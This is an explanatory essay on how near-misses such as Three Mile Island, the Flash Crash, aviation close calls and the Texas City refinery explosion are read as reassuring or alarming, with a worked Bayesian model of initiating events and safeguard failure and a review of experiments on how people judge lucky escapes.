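# How near-misses in nuclear power, finance and aviation were read, and what they suggest about AI incidents

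## Near-misses and the two ways of reading them

A near-miss is an event that could have become a catastrophe but did not. People who agree on what happened often disagree about what to conclude from it. Some take it as evidence that the safeguards work, others as evidence that the danger is greater than people had assumed. This disagreement is old in nuclear power, finance and aviation, and it has come up again over incidents with artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

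On 28 March 1979, the Unit 2 reactor at Three Mile Island, a power station in Pennsylvania, lost cooling water, and part of its core, which holds the nuclear fuel, melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, calls it the most serious accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power. Yet very little radioactive material escaped. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* estimates that the roughly 2 million people around the plant received an average dose of about 1 millirem above the usual background, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. An older edition says that about half the core melted, but that the accident did not lead to the worst case reactor experts had long feared, a breach of the containment building and a massive release of radiation.

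Rod Adams, a nuclear advocate and former naval engineer officer, finds Three Mile Island reassuring. His *What Did We Learn From Three Mile Island?* (2014) concludes that the basic design was sound, since many things went wrong and the plant still kept nearly all of the radioactive material away from people. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which investigated for six months in 1979, concluded that preventing accidents as serious as this one would take fundamental changes in the NRC's organisation, procedures and practices, and above all in its attitudes. Adams quotes the Commission's finding that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor, had it not been for human failures. He credits the designers for this, while the Commission took it as a reason to look beyond the hardware. In *A Warning*, its members complain that many of the fixes then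 being proposed, however appropriate, did not address the basic problem.

### The terms

Industries do not agree on what counts as a near-miss. In *Updating Eindhoven*, Woodier, Burnett and Sampson (2024) asked healthcare professionals, regulators and people from other high-reliability industries, and were told that no clear definition exists. Some official definitions are strict. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air transport, limits the term to occurrences "other than accidents" that affected or could have affected the safety of a flight, according to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) suggests defining a near-miss as an almost complete progression of events that one further event would have turned into an accident.

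Under definitions like these, Three Mile Island does not qualify as a near-miss, because it was an accident. It destroyed a plant that had been in commercial operation for three months, and Adams notes that the clean-up took 14 years. The Flash Crash does not qualify either. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered most of the fall within the hour, but some investors who had sold near the bottom were left with losses. People still argue over both events as near-misses because each came close to a much larger disaster, a breached containment building at Three Mile Island and a lasting market collapse in the Flash Crash. In the broad sense that this dispute requires, a near-miss can be an accident, as long as something contained the harm. Most of the aviation cases are also near-misses in the strict sense, because aircraft came close to colliding, in the air or on the ground, but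 did not.

Corcoran (2004) makes a respectable case for the broad sense in *Defining and Analyzing Precursors*, arguing that a real accident can be the forerunner of a worse one. His example is the sinking of the American submarine USS Squalus, which killed part of its crew. He treats it as a forerunner of the loss of USS Thresher, which killed everyone aboard. In both cases the hull lost its integrity. An investigator who filed the Squalus under "accidents" and asked only how to prevent a repetition would not have asked how the next sinking might be worse.

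An **initiating event** is the first failure, and a **safeguard** is any equipment, procedure or person meant to stop it from becoming a catastrophe. At Three Mile Island, the initiating event was the loss of the main pumps that sent water to the steam generators, in the non-nuclear part of the plant. The reactor shut itself down as intended and the containment building held, but two other safeguards failed. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water.

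**Defence in depth** means placing several safeguards in series, so that one failure alone does not cause a catastrophe. A University of Idaho textbook describes it as installing redundant and diverse systems, or multiple barriers, to make an event rarer or its consequences milder. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016), a history written for the NRC, observes that people in the field have not always used or defined the term consistently, so they can disagree about whether it has succeeded. When the other barriers fail and the containment holds, one person can conclude that defence in depth worked as designed, while another can conclude that it nearly failed because only one barrier was left.

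Having many layers of protection can also make failures easier to overlook, because a failure that the next layer catches does no visible harm. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, lists redundant protection among the things that can obscure signs of danger.

A **precursor** is a recorded event that completed part of a known path to a severe accident. The NRC's definition, quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, is an observed event or condition at a plant that could result in core damage when combined with one or more postulated events, such as an equipment failure or a human error. Organisations must choose how much of the path an event has to complete to count as a precursor. The National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004) explains that an organisation with a high threshold may never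 learn of a dangerous event that nobody had anticipated, while one with a low threshold may be overwhelmed by false alarms. The Academy uses "near-miss" to mean a particularly severe precursor.

Three Mile Island also had a precursor, a similar event in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, a comparable American plant. Adams reports that parts of the NRC and engineers at the reactor's supplier knew of it, but that nobody had a process for passing the information to other plants. Corcoran points out that few if any reactor engineers before 1979 would have believed that operators could fail to recognise a stuck-open relief valve, so it would be unfair to call the warning obvious. People can recognise a near-miss only if they already know the sequence of events that could lead to the accident.

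### Safeguard, improvisation or luck

Why a catastrophe failed to happen matters a good deal to what one can learn from it. Corcoran gives the outline in a half-serious equation:

accident = precursor + exacerbating factors − mitigating factors

So an event can stay small for three reasons: something planned limited it, something unplanned limited it, or something that would have made it worse was absent. More than one can apply to the same event.

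In one kind of near-miss, a designed safeguard worked. At Three Mile Island, for example, engineers had included a containment building in case the core melted, and it kept the radioactive material in.

Other near-misses ended safely because someone improvised. When an oxygen tank exploded aboard Apollo 13 in 1970, the crew survived by sheltering in the lunar module, which was built to land two of them on the Moon. The line between improvisation and a designed safeguard is not always sharp. *Safety Listening in High‐Risk Situations* describes a near-collision at Schiphol airport in 2018, in which a KLM aircraft unexpectedly broke off its landing and climbed into the path of a Transavia aircraft that had just taken off. The air traffic controller noticed and ordered both crews to turn immediately. A controller's job is to keep aircraft apart, so this was a designed safeguard, but it also depended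 on one person seeing the conflict in time and choosing the right turns.

In the remaining kind of near-miss, luck prevents the harm. In the mid-1990s a steam pipe broke at Millstone Unit 2, another American nuclear plant, and injured nobody because the workers happened to be at lunch. Corcoran compares such cases to running a red light at a busy junction and meeting no other car, which doesn't make the driver or the junction any safer than before.

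A single event can mix these. Rescuers saved half of the Squalus crew with a submarine rescue system that nobody had used before, and investigators understandably focused on it. But by Corcoran's account, they gave too little attention to what else had kept the sinking from being worse, including the depth of the water, and did not advise commanders to test in water shallow enough for unflooded compartments to survive.

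An article on PreventionWeb, a site on disaster risk, defines a near-miss as an event in which a person has a real expectation of disaster and escapes it "by chance". Anyone who accepts that definition already has some reason for alarm, since chance is no protection next time. The article also distinguishes "resilient" near-misses, which make a system look robust, from "vulnerable" ones, which make it look fragile. An article from AIHA, an association of occupational health specialists, treats these terms as ways of seeing a near-miss more than kinds of near-miss, which seems the better reading. The cause of an escape is part of the event, but whether people notice that cause, and how much weight they give it, depends on them.

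### The two arguments

The reassuring reading is the view that a near-miss shows the safeguards work, so the danger is smaller than feared. Set out as an argument, it runs:

1. Failures are bound to happen in a complex system, and the safeguards exist to stop them from becoming catastrophes.
2. A serious failure happened and put the safeguards to a real test.
3. No catastrophe followed, and the safeguards were the reason.
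4. So a failure of this kind is less likely to end in catastrophe than people had feared.

The warning reading is the view that a near-miss shows such failures happen, so the danger is larger than assumed:

1. A catastrophe needs a chain of failures, and people had judged the system safe because they thought the chain very unlikely.
2. Much of the chain has now occurred.
3. Whatever broke it this time may not break it next time.
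4. So a catastrophe is more likely than people had assumed.

Each reading has a weak premise. The reassuring reading assumes that the safeguards prevented a worse outcome, which is false when luck prevented it and doubtful when someone improvised. Even when the assumption is true, one success may not be much evidence that the safeguards would pass a harder test. The warning reading assumes that the same chain of events might not be stopped next time. That assumption is weak when the barrier is well understood and has a large margin, and applied without limit it would make every successful safeguard a cause for alarm.

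Both conclusions can be true together, because "smaller than feared" and "larger than assumed" compare the danger with different starting beliefs, often held by different people. If a member of the public in 1978 thought a melted core would certainly poison Pennsylvania, and an engineer thought a core would practically never melt, Three Mile Island gave the member of the public some reason to relax and the engineer some reason to worry. Putting numbers on this requires separate estimates of the chance of the initiating event and the chance that the safeguards then fail.

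The two camps seldom dispute each other's facts but emphasize different ones, so a reader could accept both accounts and still not know whether to be reassured. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, from the industry's association, lists among its key facts that the accident caused no injuries or deaths. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, from a group critical of the industry, focuses on the signals that the operators misread, such as temperature readings above the top of the scale, which they attributed to broken instruments.

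Events with no damage raise the same difficulty. Georgetown University's article reports on a study by the risk analysts Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who cite a month of surveillance data from four American airports. No aircraft collided on a taxiway that month, but aircraft came within 3 seconds of a possible collision 21 times at Atlanta and 6 times at Minneapolis-St. Paul. The analysts ask whether Atlanta is the more dangerous airport or its people are more skilled at handling aircraft close together.

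According to Georgetown University, near-collisions were 31 percent more frequent at Atlanta than at Minneapolis, but the counts it prints do not support this. Atlanta had 21 near-collisions in 253,360 encounters between aircraft, about 8 per 100,000, and Minneapolis had 6 in 64,607, about 9 per 100,000. Memphis stands out, with 5 in only 16,433, about 30 per 100,000. The analysts' question is still worth asking about Memphis. A high rate of near-collisions without a collision is consistent with a skilled airport and with a careless one that was lucky for a month. Telling them apart requires knowing why the aircraft missed each other, which the counts do not include.

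### What it means for a reading to prevail

A reading can win without being right. March, Sproull and Tamuz (2003), in *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, describe organisations as balancing two needs when they interpret a rare event: the need to agree on what it meant, and the need to get the history correct. A reading prevails, in the sense used for the cases that follow, when it shapes one or more of these:

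- **Rules.** Regulators who accept the warning reading tighten requirements; those who accept the reassuring reading leave them alone or relax them.
- **Investment.** Companies and lenders go on building, or stop. This measure needs care, since money moves for many reasons. Orders for new American reactors, as Adams notes, had dried up several years before Three Mile Island.
- **Public opinion.** People come to trust the technology more, or less.
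- **Later citation.** Years afterwards, writers bring the event up as a success or as an omen. A caption in Macmillan's *Three Mile Island Nuclear Power Plant*, from a textbook, credits "the operators and safety systems" with preventing a serious nuclear accident. That is a generous way to describe operators whose actions, on the NRC's account, uncovered the core.

The four can diverge because different people decide them, and mistakes have different consequences for each person. A regulator who relaxes too early may have to answer for a disaster, an investor who stays invested too long loses money, and a textbook author who draws the wrong lesson loses almost nothing.

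## When a contained failure should raise or lower the estimated risk

A catastrophe takes two things: an initiating event has to occur, and the safeguards then have to fail. Let r be the rate of initiating events, for instance the number per reactor per year, and let q be the chance that the safeguards fail once an initiating event has occurred. Then

expected rate of catastrophes = r × q

A contained failure is a reason to raise the estimate of r, because an initiating event happened, and to lower the estimate of q, because the safeguards held. People who read the failure as a warning rely on the change in r, while those who find it reassuring rely on the change in q. Whether the estimated risk goes up or down depends on which estimate moves further, and reasonable people can disagree about that.

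### Two observers and one failure

Suppose that a fleet of reactors runs for another 500 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). In that time it has one initiating event, which the safeguards contain. Two observers, A and B, agree on what happened. Beforehand, they also agreed that initiating events happen about once in 1,000 reactor-years, but they differed in how sure they were of that rate and in what they thought of the safeguards. The numbers here are invented.

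Observer A has seen little of initiating events but a fair amount of the safeguards. It is as though A had seen one initiating event in 1,000 reactor-years and ten tests of the safeguards, one of which they failed. A's belief about r is a Gamma(1, 1000) distribution and A's belief about q is a Beta(1, 9) distribution. Each distribution describes how A's belief is spread over the possible values. The numbers in brackets represent past events and past exposure for the gamma distribution, and past failures and past successes for the beta distribution. An engineer who has never seen the safeguards tested in earnest might still have reason, from bench tests or similar plants, to be as confident as if she had seen ten tests.

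Observer B has a good idea of how often initiating events occur, equivalent to having seen ten in 10,000 reactor-years, so B's belief about their rate is Gamma(10, 10000). But B knows almost nothing about the safeguards, so B's belief about q is Beta(1, 1), which gives every value from 0 to 1 equal weight and has a mean of one half.

Each observer updates by adding one event and 500 reactor-years to the record for r, and one success to the record for q. A's estimate of r rises from 1/1,000 to 2/1,500, and B's from 10/10,000 to 11/10,500.

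| | Observer A | Observer B |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating events per reactor-year (r) | 0.00100 → 0.00133 | 0.00100 → 0.00105 |
| Chance that the safeguards fail (q) | 0.10 → 0.09 | 0.50 → 0.33 |
| Catastrophes per reactor-year (r × q) | 0.00010 → 0.00012 | 0.00050 → 0.00035 |
| Change in estimated risk | up 21% | down 30% |

A should be more worried after the event and B less worried, and neither has made a mistake. B's estimate of the reactors' danger was five times A's before the event and is still nearly three times A's after it.

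Multiplying the two averages is valid here because each observer treats r and q as independent. Learning that initiating events are common would not change either observer's opinion of the safeguards.

### What decides the direction

Whether a contained failure raises or lowers the estimated risk depends on whether the observer knew less about how often initiating events occur or about how well the safeguards work. A's estimate rises because the new event doubles the number on record, while one more success barely changes a record of ten tests. B had already recorded ten initiating events but knew almost nothing about the safeguards, so B learns little from the event and much more from the success, and the estimate falls.

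The contained failure itself, leaving aside the 500 years of operation, raises the estimated risk exactly when the observer's record holds fewer initiating events than tests of the safeguards, and lowers it exactly when the record holds more. It therefore raises A's estimate, which rests on one event and ten tests, and lowers B's, which rests on ten events and two tests.

If the numbers are equal, the event doesn't change the estimated risk. This is the case for someone who has learned everything from a single history in which every initiating event also tested the safeguards. Their estimate of r × q is the number of catastrophes divided by the years of operation, and a contained failure doesn't add to the number of catastrophes. A contained failure can change the estimate only for people who have other evidence about r or q, so much of the argument over a near-miss is properly about that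 evidence.

The years of operation also matter, because years without an initiating event are evidence that such events are rare. If the one contained failure had come after 2,000 further reactor-years, A's estimate of r would have fallen from 1/1,000 to 2/3,000, and both parts of A's risk estimate would have improved.

In British air traffic control, the rate of risk-bearing incidents is known much better than the chance that one ends badly. *When is a near miss not a near miss?* (2016), from NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company, reports almost 11 million flights through the UK in five years and only two risk-bearing incidents for which the company was responsible. Both ended safely, though the article calls them "two too many". The number of flights is large enough to show that such incidents are very rare, which is reassuring. The two safe outcomes add little reassurance, because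 an observer who began with B's ignorance of the safeguards would still put the chance of failure at one in four after seeing them.

In the model, past events change what an observer should believe about r and q, but not r and q themselves, so a run of near-misses does not make an accident "due". AIHA's article describes the gambler's fallacy of thinking that it does, and the opposite belief that the next event after such a run will be another near-miss.

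### Safeguards that fail together

The model represents all the safeguards with one number, q, which people often calculate by multiplying the safeguards' individual failure rates. Two safeguards that each fail one time in ten will both fail one time in a hundred if their failures are unrelated. But if a single maintenance mistake disables both one time in twenty, q is at least one in twenty, however reliable each safeguard is otherwise.

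John Downer discusses how safeguards can conflict in Risk & Regulation's *Special Issue on Close Calls, Near Misses and Early Warnings* (2010). In July 2002 a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after an air traffic controller and the aircraft's automatic collision-avoidance systems gave conflicting instructions. The Russian crew had been trained to give priority to the controller and the DHL crew to the automatic system, so both aircraft descended. Multiplying the failure rates of controllers and collision-avoidance systems would not have captured this risk, because it came from having both safeguards.

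Downer also recounts the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which small events, each harmless alone, combine in ways no engineer anticipated. Perrow's example is Three Mile Island, where moisture from a blocked filter tripped valves on the cold-water supply, and the backup valves also happened to be closed. If Perrow is right, nobody can list all the dangerous combinations in advance, and a value of q calculated by multiplication will tend to be too low.

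Shared causes also limit how much one success can prove. Suppose nine in ten initiating events are ordinary, and the safeguards fail in one in a hundred of these. The other one in ten are events like floods, which also damage the safeguards, so the safeguards fail in nine out of ten of them. The overall probability that the safeguards fail, q, is then about one in ten, and floods account for more than 90% of the catastrophes. A contained failure is almost certain to be an ordinary event, which the safeguards were always likely to contain. An observer who counts it as a success for the safeguards in general will be too easily reassured, because it is no evidence of how they perform in a flood.

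### Escapes owed to luck

An accident may have been avoided by chance rather than by the safeguards credited so far. *Reducing mid-air collision risk in controlled airspace* (Brooker, 2005) defines a hazardous situation as one in which the outcome was not "system controlled" and some possible outcomes were seriously bad. Under this definition, a safe outcome does not show that the system produced it. The US Bureau of Transportation Statistics makes a similar distinction in its table of near midair collisions. One class covers aircraft that missed each other by chance, usually by less than 100 feet. Another covers encounters that would probably have ended in a collision if neither pilot had acted.

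If luck prevented the harm, the event counts as a failure of the safeguards. A's record for q becomes two failures and nine successes, and B's becomes two failures and one success. The product r × q is now the estimated rate of events that get past the safeguards and leave the outcome to chance. It rises from 0.00010 to 0.00024 for A and from 0.00050 to 0.00070 for B. So although B was right to be reassured when the safeguards had worked, B should now raise the estimate by 40%.

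A lucky escape is some evidence that such events usually end well, but the evidence can be weak. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured nearly 200. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, also writing in Risk & Regulation, describes how operators overfilled a column until petrol escaped from the top of a tower, fell to the ground and formed a cloud of vapour, which then caught fire. In the previous ten years the same tower had released vapour at or near ground level six times, and none of the clouds had ignited. Luck was not the only reason, since firefighters had sometimes sprayed the cloud to make ignition less likely.

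Someone with no prior idea of how often such clouds ignite could count these six releases as successes. By the same arithmetic that B used, the chance of ignition next time would be one in eight. At six releases every ten years, even this generous treatment of the record gives an alarming rate of about one explosion every 13 years.

### Failures that nobody reports

Nobody at Texas City had a single record of the six releases from which to do this calculation. Hopkins reports that investigators had to reconstruct the history from various sources after the explosion. The refinery's managers judged safety by injuries to workers, most of which come from slips, trips and falls. The injury rate was low, and Hopkins thinks it would have given BP's chief executive unwarranted confidence.

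Definitions and incentives keep other events out of the record. Tamuz describes a near miss over New York's La Guardia Airport that controllers did not report because it did not meet the formal definition of an operational error. She also compares two American reporting systems. A pilot who broke a rule during a near midair collision and reported the event to the Federal Aviation Administration, the aviation regulator, could face enforcement action based on his own report. If he reported it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential scheme that NASA manages, he might get limited immunity. The number of reports rises and falls with such incentives, so Tamuz does not consider it a reliable measure of how often things go wrong. She thinks automatic surveillance gives better counts but less information about causes.

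How much missing reports distort a risk estimate depends on how the analyst uses the reports that were made. Suppose that in 10,000 years of operation a system has 100 initiating events, 10 of which end in catastrophe, and that people report every catastrophe but only half of the contained failures. The record then shows 55 events. The apparent rate of initiating events, r, is 0.0055 a year instead of 0.01, and the apparent chance that one ends in catastrophe, q, is 18% instead of 10%. These errors cancel, so r × q is still one catastrophe in 1,000 years. But if the analyst takes r from the reports and q from engineering tests, the estimate is only a little more than half the true rate. A change in reporting is also a problem, since newly promising immunity to people who report could double the number of reports while flying stayed just as safe.

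Incident figures can also leave out exposure. Flight Safety Foundation's *The Need for Learning From All Operations* (2022) compares two sectors of airspace, Blue and Red. In Blue, 70% of incidents happen while aircraft are climbing or descending, which is also how they spend 70% of their flight time. In Red, climbs and descents account for 50% of incidents but only 10% of flight time, so they produce far more than their share of incidents. Workshop audiences given the incident percentages usually say that Blue has the bigger problem with climbs and descents.

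### Systems that change between events

Counting old and new events together assumes that they come from the same system. Six years before the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery, BP ordered a 25% cut in operating costs, which Hopkins says the refinery could achieve only by cutting maintenance, training and safety staff. Any release that ended harmlessly before the cut happened at a better-staffed plant, so it was weaker evidence about the plant in 2005 than a simple count would imply.

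Discounting old evidence can also turn an increase in the estimated risk into a decrease. Suppose Observer A learns that the operators have replaced the safeguards since those ten tests. A might still think that one failure in ten is the best guess, but give the old tests only a tenth of their former weight. The latest success then counts for much more, and the contained failure lowers A's estimate of the risk by a third instead of raising it by 21%.

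A near-miss can change the system. If the operators make repairs, r or q may fall below any value in the record. If they conclude that their precautions were excessive, q may rise. AIHA's article calls the second tendency "learned overconfidence", in which people who have never had a serious accident come to feel that precautions are unnecessary. To estimate the risk after a near-miss, an outsider therefore needs to find out what the operators did next.

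### Learning from one event

With only one or two events, any count is a poor guide, and the two observers' answers depend mostly on what they believed at the start. March and colleagues, in a paper first published in 1991, discussed this problem for organisations in general. They treat an avoided collision as evidence of both danger and safety, because two aircraft came close enough to need avoiding action and somebody took it in time. The two-factor model treats the danger as evidence about r and the safety as evidence about q, but an organisation still has to decide what to conclude from a single event.

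According to a summary on the website of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, March and colleagues review two strategies for learning from rare events, which are to experience the event more richly and to simulate experience the organisation has not had. The Flight Safety Foundation adopts the first when it recommends treating an unusual event as a detailed story made up of many smaller events, and asking people with different expertise to interpret it. Three Mile Island was one test of the plant's safeguards as a whole, but it also tested a relief valve, the instruments, the operators' training and the containment building. The results differed, and an engineer can compare each with other evidence about the same part.

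One way to simulate experience is to study near-histories, which are events that almost happened. The reasoning is that the same conditions could have produced several outcomes, so an organisation that studies only the actual one wastes much of its evidence. *On the application of near accident data to risk analysis* (Khakzad, Khan and Paltrinieri, 2014) proposes a statistical method for using near-accident data to estimate the risk of major accidents that are too rare to count directly. The NRC has long made similar estimates from its own precursor records.

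Near-misses can give warning before anyone is hurt. Tamuz reports that analysts at the Aviation Safety Reporting System noticed skilled pilots almost losing control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even though they were following at the prescribed distance. These incidents were enough to show that the distance was too short. But the finding did not reach the FAA officials who could have increased the distance, and they acted only after several accidents.

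The estimate depends on which near-history an analyst chooses to consider. One analyst of Three Mile Island might ask what would have happened if the relief valve had stayed open longer, and conclude that the accident could have been worse, while another might ask what would have happened if the operators had left the emergency cooling alone, and conclude that it could have been minor. Both questions are reasonable. March and colleagues do not claim that their methods guarantee agreement or even valid knowledge, and experiments have found that people tend to interpret such events in line with their existing attitudes.

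## Experiments on how people judge near-misses

In three studies, the psychologist Scott Plous gave supporters and opponents of a technology identical accounts of breakdowns that had stopped short of catastrophe. Supporters focused on the safeguards, which had worked, and thought a catastrophe less likely than before, while opponents focused on the breakdown itself and thought one more likely. Plous published the results in 1991 as *Biases in the Assimilation of Technological Breakdowns*.

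Outside the laboratory, people who disagree about an accident often get their news from different sources, which makes it hard to tell why they disagree. Plous's participants had all read the same material, so their disagreement had to come from what they already knew or believed.

Psychologists call the tendency to take mixed evidence as support for what one already believed **biased assimilation**. The name comes from an experiment that Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published in 1979. Half of their 48 students supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Every student read about two studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. Both sides thought the study they agreed with was better research, and both reported holding their original view more strongly afterwards.

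Plous's participants had an easier task than these students, who had to find fault with a study to dismiss it. An account of a contained breakdown describes both a failure and its containment, so a reader can focus on the one that supports her view without denying the other. The nuclear industry and its critics do much the same with Three Mile Island, agreeing on the facts but citing different ones.

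The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Lord and his colleagues asked the students how much their own views had changed, and people may say they feel more strongly when their opinion has hardly moved. Later researchers who measured attitudes directly, before and after, often found little or no polarisation. People on opposite sides may well interpret a near-miss differently without their views moving much further apart.

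### Opposite conclusions without bias

Two people can draw opposite conclusions from the same event without being biased, as the example of observers A and B showed. But the supporters and opponents in Plous's research moved further apart, whereas A and B moved closer together because B, who was reassured, had been the more worried of the two.

Even moving apart can be reasonable, if supporters are mainly unsure about the safeguards and opponents about how often breakdowns occur. But it would be quite a coincidence if people's opinions of a technology matched the gaps in their knowledge in this way, and it is simpler to suppose that they noticed what suited them. That doesn't prove the simpler explanation, and Plous's word "biases" is a little stronger than opposite reactions alone can justify.

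An experimenter could separate the two explanations by asking for two estimates instead of one, both before and after people read the account. One would be how often breakdowns happen, and the other how often the safeguards fail to stop them. A supporter who reasons well may become less worried overall, but she should also raise her estimate of how often breakdowns happen, unless she already had a long record to go on. Otherwise, if she leaves that estimate unchanged, she has ignored part of the evidence, as has an opponent who gives the safeguards no credit for working.

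### Managers who got lucky

Many people who hear about a near-miss have no strong feelings about the technology. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) examines how such people judge events in which chance helped prevent a failure. Dillon and Tinsley suspected that organisations learn from obvious failures but find it harder to learn from lucky escapes.

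In one experiment, students, NASA staff and contractors assessed a fictional manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. The manager was short of time and had not investigated a possible design flaw or obtained a peer review. Some participants read that the mission went smoothly. Others read that the flaw caused a problem after launch, but the sun's position happened to let the craft send back its data anyway. The rest read that the sun was in the wrong position and the mission failed.

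Participants judged the manager about as favorably after the near-miss as after the trouble-free mission, and less favorably after the failure. Yet he had made the same decisions each time, and the near-miss differed from the failure only in the position of the sun.

The participants knew what the manager had done, so they had less reason to judge him by results. Doing so can be sensible when one knows little about a manager's decisions, because good decisions tend to produce good results. The near-miss, unlike the smooth mission, also showed that the flaw was real and that the investigation he skipped might have found it. If anything, the participants should have been harder on him after the near-miss. An organisation that judges managers as the participants did will promote some of them for being lucky, and they will have little reason to change their habits.

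Dillon and Tinsley then asked whether hearing about a near-miss leads people to take more risks. Participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover when doing so might damage its wheels. Everyone saw the same failure data, but screenshots published with the paper show that one group also read a final paragraph about an earlier near-miss. That group was more willing to take the risk.

Part of the research used a computer simulation in which students entered the rover's operations day by day and could press buttons for more information, including estimates of wheel damage. The instructions described payoffs to the students, so they had something to gain or lose, though less than the value of a rover.

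Whether the extra paragraph should have changed anyone's decision depends on how far participants could trust the failure data. If the stated chance of failure already took account of all past missions, the story of one that survived added no information, and driving on because of it was a mistake. But a participant who took the figure for an engineer's rough guess might reasonably have treated the earlier mission as slight further evidence. That defence is stronger if the earlier mission survived because of something about the rover than if it survived by luck.

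### Disasters that did not happen and disasters that almost did

After their spacecraft research, Dillon and Tinsley studied hurricanes with Matthew Cronin of George Mason University. In *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011), they gave members of the public and professional risk experts decisions about buying flood insurance and evacuating before a hurricane. According to a press release on Newswise, participants with a past near-miss bought less insurance than the others, and sometimes none. They were also less willing to evacuate, despite having information that the risk was high.

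The experts made the same choices as the public. Knowing about risk in general apparently did not stop them from taking reassurance from a particular lucky escape. Dillon suggests that people may accept that chance played a part and still come to see the good outcome as more certain.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people's reaction to a near-miss depends on how they interpret it. When participants saw a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur, they underestimated the next danger and took fewer precautions, but seeing it as a disaster that almost happened offset this effect. They found the same pattern for a household deciding whether to evacuate, a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and an oil rig in the path of a storm, with participants who had differing amounts of real experience of such hazards.

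One event can support both interpretations. When the security expert Schneier (2015) posted the research on his blog, in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, a reader responded who had once been stabbed in the cheek. He said he would have lost an eye if the knife had landed two inches one way, and that it would have missed his face if it had landed two inches the other way.

Tinsley and her colleagues write that recognising a near-miss as an almost-disaster encourages more precaution. This may not mean that people become more careful than they would have been without the near-miss. According to AIHA's article on the research, people who hear about such a near-miss are about as likely to take precautions as people who have heard about no near-miss.

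A later hurricane experiment supports AIHA's interpretation. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), Dillon and Tinsley compared three groups. One heard about a near-miss with no bad consequences, one heard about a near-miss in which the harm was prominent, and one heard about no near-miss. The first group was less likely to take protective measures than either of the others. So drawing attention to the harm mostly undoes the complacency that a harmless near-miss produces. It encourages more precaution than an account in which nothing bad happened, but that is a low standard.

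This favors the reassuring reading among people who have not taken sides. They tend to relax if nobody mentions what could have gone wrong, and to stay about as worried as they were before if somebody does. AIHA goes further, calling the research "unequivocal" in finding that people are much more likely to be reassured than alarmed. That is too strong for a near-miss involving a technology people already oppose, since Plous found that opponents became more worried.

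The experiments also differ in what prevented the disaster. Tinsley and her colleagues limit their definition to "chance-dependent good outcomes" and exclude last-minute heroic efforts, so the reassurance they criticise comes from luck. In Plous's accounts, safeguards worked. The supporters he studied may have given those safeguards too much credit, but some was due, so the hurricane findings do not show that people who took comfort from the containment building at Three Mile Island were making the same mistake.

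### Why a lucky escape is reassuring

Risk depends on both the likelihood of an event and its consequences. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, thinks that a near-miss works through people's memories to make the consequences feel less dangerous, without changing their estimate of the likelihood, although a lower estimate would be the more obvious explanation. A person could therefore repeat the forecaster's figure correctly and still stay at home because they imagine a mild hurricane.

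If this is right, giving people better figures will do little to correct the effect. Dillon therefore recommends that officials pay attention to the story that accompanies the figures, and add information about possible harm for people whose past escapes have made them feel safe.

The 2015 experiment tested two other explanations. One was that people who take fewer precautions are more willing to take risks, but this willingness was about the same in all the groups. The other was optimism. People who had escaped without obvious signs of damage felt more optimistic in general and protected themselves less. Dillon and Tinsley conclude that these near-misses led people to take fewer precautions partly by making them more optimistic. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that near-miss information changes decisions, because the researchers controlled who received the information but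 not who felt optimistic. Some other change in mood or attention could have caused both the optimism and the choice to take fewer precautions.

Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, proposes that how abstractly people think affects how they judge near-misses. Kirshner argues that people who are thinking concretely give too much weight to the details of the case in front of them and too little to the base rate, which is how often something happens in general, such as how often storms of a certain strength damage houses. A near-miss provides many such details, including the good outcome.

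He tested the idea in four studies. In the first, people who tended to think more abstractly were more critical of a project manager responsible for a near-miss. That was only a correlation, so in the second he prompted some participants to think abstractly and others to think concretely, and the second group rated the manager more highly. In the third, he extended the idea to personal decisions about natural disasters and found evidence that neglect of base rates explained the effect. In the fourth, people's decisions also depended on how far away in time the near-miss was.

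In Kirshner's account, a person neglects the base rate, failing to use the stated probability, whereas Dillon's hurricane resident accepts the probability but worries less about the consequences. Both people stay at home, so their choice alone cannot show which account is right. The difference matters for someone writing a warning, because displaying the probability more prominently might help a person who neglects the base rate but would not help Dillon's resident.

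### Imagined storms and real ones

Nearly all the participants were responding to a hypothetical disaster, with no home or family at risk. The researchers had also chosen which near-miss to mention and presented it just before the decision. Someone who hears a real hurricane warning has the television, the neighbours and the traffic to think about, and may not think of the last storm at all. These experiments can therefore show that near-miss information changes some decisions, but not how often it does so in ordinary life.

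Dillon describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of real decisions during two hurricanes in 1996. People in South Carolina evacuated when Hurricane Bertha threatened the state, but it struck North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran arrived later that season. Dow and Cutter studied whether the unnecessary evacuation for Bertha had made people ignore the warnings about Fran, and found that it had played only a minor part in their decisions.

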